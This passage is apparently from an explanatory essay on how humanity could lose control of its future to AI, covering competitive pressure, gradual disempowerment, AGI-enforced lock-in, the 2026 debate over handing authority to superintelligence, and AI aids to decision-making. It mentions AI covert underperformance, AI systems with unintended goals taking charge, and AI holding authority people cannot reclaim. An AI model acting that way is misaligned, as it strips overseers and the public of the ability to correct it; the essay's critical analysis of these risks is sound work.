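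Assadi's main historical example is the rise of agriculture. Farming fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming. Over thousands of years almost everyone became a farmer, although early farmers were sicker and more malnourished than foragers. Nobody in the Stone Age could have organised a worldwide choice between the two ways of life.

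Even a small advantage is enough if it lasts. If farmers had increased just 0.1 percent a year faster than foragers, the ratio of farmers to foragers would have risen about 148-fold in 5,000 years (1.001^5000).

Competition probably doesn't explain the whole shift to farming. Genetic studies suggest that in central Anatolia, one of the earliest farming regions, local foragers took up farming themselves, and they may have had good reasons. But later generations could hardly go back, because there were soon far too many people to live by hunting and gathering.

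Assadi suggests estimating the chance of an evolutionary future by multiplying the chances that each of the three safeguards will be missing. As an illustration, suppose each has a 30 percent chance of arising if the others haven't. The chance that none arises is then 0.7^3, or about 34 percent. To dismiss the possibility by putting it below 1 percent, a person would have to be confident enough to give each safeguard a chance of about 79 percent.

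The calculation assumes that competition always wins when the safeguards are missing, but modern history gives some reason to doubt this. Many countries, for instance, restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions may hold back their economies. Assadi replies that countries may not always be free to make such choices. Most people now live far above subsistence and can tolerate some inefficiency, but income per person can't grow forever. Technology has also changed too quickly for competition to eliminate institutions that are slightly less efficient, and competition would have more time if progress slowed.

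Assadi's future scenarios are more speculative. In one, digital minds become the world's main workers and decision-makers. People could copy the ones that worked hardest and alter them to work even harder, until the minds' goals no longer resembled anything their makers wanted. A later generation might stop this competition, but competition would already have shaped the values that guided its choices.

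### When institutions no longer need people

Competition could also weaken human influence from inside institutions that people still formally run. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the case in six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures now give people roughly what they want, though far from perfectly.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
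3. If AI replaces that work, people will have less influence of both kinds.
4. Where institutions already reward harmful behaviour, AI systems may respond to those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on influencing governments.
6. If all these systems drift away from human interests together, people may lose the ability to command resources or influence events.

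English history illustrates the second step. Charles I ruled without Parliament from 1629 until 1640, when he had to summon it again to raise money for a war against the Scots. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. Oil-rich states are an imperfect test of this. Many are undemocratic, but political scientists disagree about whether oil is the cause, and Norway stayed democratic after it found oil in 1969.

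The dependence is easier to measure in the economy. Pay for labour has stayed at around 60 percent of US national output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent. Workers earn money by doing useful work and spend it on what they want. If AI did nearly all the work, they would need another source of income to have much effect on what companies produce.

Individual decisions could lead to a permanent loss of control without anyone intending it. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose customers to a faster rival. Investors may prefer AI because a company can copy it in minutes, while an expert takes years to train. Students may stop learning skills they expect machines to take over, which would leave employers with fewer people to hire and another reason to use AI.

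People might not notice the loss because they could be getting richer. Suppose human income doubled while the whole economy grew 100-fold. People's share of income would fall from 100 percent to 2 percent, and companies would mostly serve someone or something else. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In their worse case, absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

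One objection is that ordinary people gained political influence while machines took over most farm work. More than half of American workers farmed in 1850, and fewer than 2 percent do now. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines either made workers more productive or replaced them at narrow tasks, so people could move to other work. AI may eventually do almost all cognitive work, including the work in newly created jobs.

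The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers facing automation to horses. American farmers and hauliers found more uses for horses throughout the nineteenth century, but once engines could do nearly everything a horse could, the number of horses and mules fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. Unlike horses, people can vote and own shares, so they could live on profits, pensions or public payments after losing their jobs. The comparison is a good reason to expect wages to fall if AI replaces human work completely, but a weaker reason to expect people to lose everything else.

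States and owners also have strong reasons to keep authority for themselves. A government is unlikely to want an army it can't command, and shareholders can dismiss managers who let software ignore their interests. These incentives make it less likely that everyone loses control, but they don't protect people who are neither officials nor large shareholders.

Formal authority can also outlast real influence. British monarchs had good reason to keep their power over legislation, and bills still need royal assent to become law, but no monarch has refused it since 1708. A board of directors might likewise approve thousands of AI recommendations a day without understanding them.

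*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment all assume AI progress will continue without interruption. That assumption looks reasonable for now, but a long pause would give legislatures time to respond. The incentives that Kulveit and colleagues describe are real and familiar, but their claim that disempowerment would be permanent is an untested prediction, because institutions have never stopped needing people altogether.

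### Lock-in

The danger could also come from a few people having too much control. The Spanish dictator Francisco Franco tried to preserve his regime by naming Prince Juan Carlos as his successor in 1969. After Franco died in 1975, Juan Carlos supported reform, and by the end of 1978 Spain had a democratic constitution. Dictators have always had to rely on other people, who age, change their minds and have aims of their own.

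*AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, could remove this limit. An institution run by AGI could then pursue almost any goal for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

For a loss of control to become permanent, the founders of the institution in control would first have to preserve their goals accurately. Written constitutions leave gaps that later readers interpret in their own way. An AI system could store a detailed set of values, and the institution could consult the system about each new case. Digital files can also include extra information that lets a computer detect and repair errors, and keeping copies in many places would protect the files from a local disaster.

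The institution would also need workers that stayed loyal to those goals. AI systems might change as they learned, so the institution could regularly reset them or have fresh copies check important decisions. It could also have several copies vote on a decision. If each of nine copies had an independent 10 percent chance of going wrong, a majority would go wrong only about 0.09 percent of the time. Voting wouldn't help if the same experience misled all of them.

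Finally, outsiders would have to be unable to destroy the institution. *AGI and Lock-in* considers the case where most of the world's economic and military powers agree to create it and allow it to defend itself. It could then use cheap AI labour to watch for anyone building a rival institution or weapons of mass destruction. It could also keep copies of everything essential around the world, with power supplies that would work even if dust from an asteroid impact blocked the sun for years.

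To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution would need a yearly risk of collapse below about 1 in 1.4 million. Even a risk of 1 in 10,000 each year, the same as the yearly chance of the flood level in the strictest old Dutch standard, would give it about a 37 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years and practically no chance of lasting a million.

Nobody has shown that AI can be this reliable. OpenAI's report on covert underperformance made clear that developers can't yet ensure an AI system has the goals they intend. But *AGI and Lock-in* warns that continued failure on this problem wouldn't necessarily be reassuring, because if people kept building more capable systems anyway, AI systems with unintended goals might end up in charge instead.

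*AGI and Lock-in* argues that lock-in is possible, but leaves open how likely it is. Perhaps almost nobody would create an institution that they couldn't change later, but it would only have to happen once for a loss of control to become permanent.

### Deliberate handover

Some people who work on AI expect humanity to give up control knowingly. This is usually called handover, and its supporters' view is called handoverism. In Teslo (2026), *Handing over humanity*, an employee of a large AI company says he doesn't prefer this outcome but sees no alternative once superintelligence exists. He also says he would choose it over everyone dying.

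Others think handover could be a good outcome. Teslo quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose a direction for itself and humanity if people were first satisfied that it was fully aligned with human values. Williams (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that Teslo estimates 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports handover, with a larger share inside AI companies. This is one writer's estimate, and the true figure could be quite different.

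The dispute became public in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) cited unnamed sources who said some Anthropic employees thought people would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters reason that once AI is demonstrably better than people at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to let it decide would lead to deaths. They compare handing over authority to letting self-driving cars replace human drivers after the cars have proved safer.

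Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the idea the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that he thinks AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he didn't address his earlier remarks, including one in February that society would want to "turn it over" to AI in safety-critical cases. Williams doubts the denial, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds it consistent with Amodei's other public statements. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

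Leaders of rival companies have also spoken against handing over control. Alexandr Wang of Meta said people shouldn't accept it, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. All these companies compete with one another and face a public backlash against AI, so their leaders' statements are weak evidence of what any of them would do with a superintelligent system.

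Teslo objects that it is hard to see what democracy would mean after a handover to AI, or when most of humanity would have consented to it. She also doubts that anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, objects on religious grounds that God gave dominion over the earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

The comparison with self-driving cars offers only limited support for letting an AI govern humanity. A passenger still chooses the destination and can take a taxi or a train the next day. Regulators can compare millions of trips and correct the software after a crash. They would have no such record for an AI governing humanity, and if the first handover were permanent, people couldn't try again. Good results in medicine or driving are a reason to let AI do more in those fields, but they aren't enough to justify giving it authority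 that people can't take back.

People can delegate decisions to AI and keep control as long as they can take those decisions back, but a legal right to do so isn't always enough. The pilots of Air France Flight 447 had no training in flying by hand at cruising altitude with unreliable airspeed readings, and they lost control of the aircraft after the autopilot disconnected. A government that had relied on AI for decades could similarly lack people with the skills to manage its economy or power grid without it.

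Mowshowitz doesn't want a handover but thinks the companies have no better plan. He considers every alternative he knows of worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligence at all. The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes one alternative, in which trustworthy AI systems monitor others and stay ahead of any dangerous ones. Mowshowitz replies that this would require a limit on how fast AI improves, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

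Mowshowitz's criticism of current plans is fair, but a handover isn't inevitable just because nobody has a good plan in 2026. By December the argument had spread beyond AI companies and become a debate about human sovereignty. Marshall (2026) writes in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty* that the world is approaching a point where key decisions could pass from humans to machines. Voters and governments may still refuse to let that happen.

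### AI as an aid to collective decisions

AI could also make people better at controlling their future. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that AI systems will help with forecasting, checking facts and giving policy advice. A legislature could use them to compare the likely effects of pension reforms over 50 years, or to check whether an agency's past forecasts were accurate. People would still make the decisions, but with more time and better information.

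Coordination might improve too. Two governments can fail to reach a mutually beneficial agreement because each suspects the other of lying or expects it to break its promise later. The negotiations over nuclear weapons in 1946 failed partly for this reason. Assadi suggests that advanced lie detection, if it is possible, could help with future agreements. AI systems might also inspect a rival's computers for forbidden work without revealing the rival's other secrets, though governments would have to trust the inspecting system.

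AGI could even help humanity avoid an evolutionary future, since a group that decided what goals to give the systems could have them enforce rules against unwanted competition. But this could also lock in that group's goals. Lie detection carries a similar risk, because a dictator could use the same tool that tests a foreign minister's sincerity to find disloyal officials. The benefits therefore depend heavily on who controls these tools and whether anyone can overrule them.

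### Decisions that cannot wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse would postpone many hard questions until trustworthy AI can help answer them, except those that arise before then or where the chance to act will have passed by then. A law against using AI to seize power, for example, has to be in place before anyone can do so. They also want early work on rules for resources in space and on what rights, if any, AI systems should have.

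Some agreements are easier to reach while nobody knows who will benefit from breaking them. In 1967 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Outer Space Treaty, which forbids countries to claim the moon as their territory. A country that already had mines there would have been much less willing to sign. Astronauts landed on the moon two years later, and the United States made no claim. The treaty has been easy to keep so far because owning part of the moon would have brought little profit.

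People who have to decide early can still avoid a permanent decision. MacAskill has proposed making major new global institutions explicitly temporary, so that they end unless governments renew them. Later generations would then get regular chances to change them without first having to defeat everyone who benefits from the status quo.

British income tax expires every April unless Parliament renews it. Robert Peel brought the tax back in 1842 for three years, and it still exists. An expiry date therefore doesn't guarantee that anything will end, but ministers have to ask Parliament for permission to continue the tax every year.

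Expiry dates are much less effective against someone who can ignore them. The Roman republic limited emergency dictatorships to six months, but Sulla ignored that limit, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. A leader whose army and police consisted of obedient AI systems might find such a limit even easier to ignore, because there would be no human soldiers to refuse orders. Temporary arrangements would therefore work better if several independent bodies had to approve any change to the instructions of the most powerful systems.

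Some protections may be worth making permanent. Germany's 1949 constitution allows a two-thirds majority in both chambers of parliament to change most articles, but forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. *AGI and Lock-in* similarly suggests that liberal democracy may need some kinds of stability to survive in the long run. But the German constitution's last article allows Germans to replace it with a new one. If AI systems enforced a permanent rule, later generations might be unable to replace it, even if it turned out to be a mistake.
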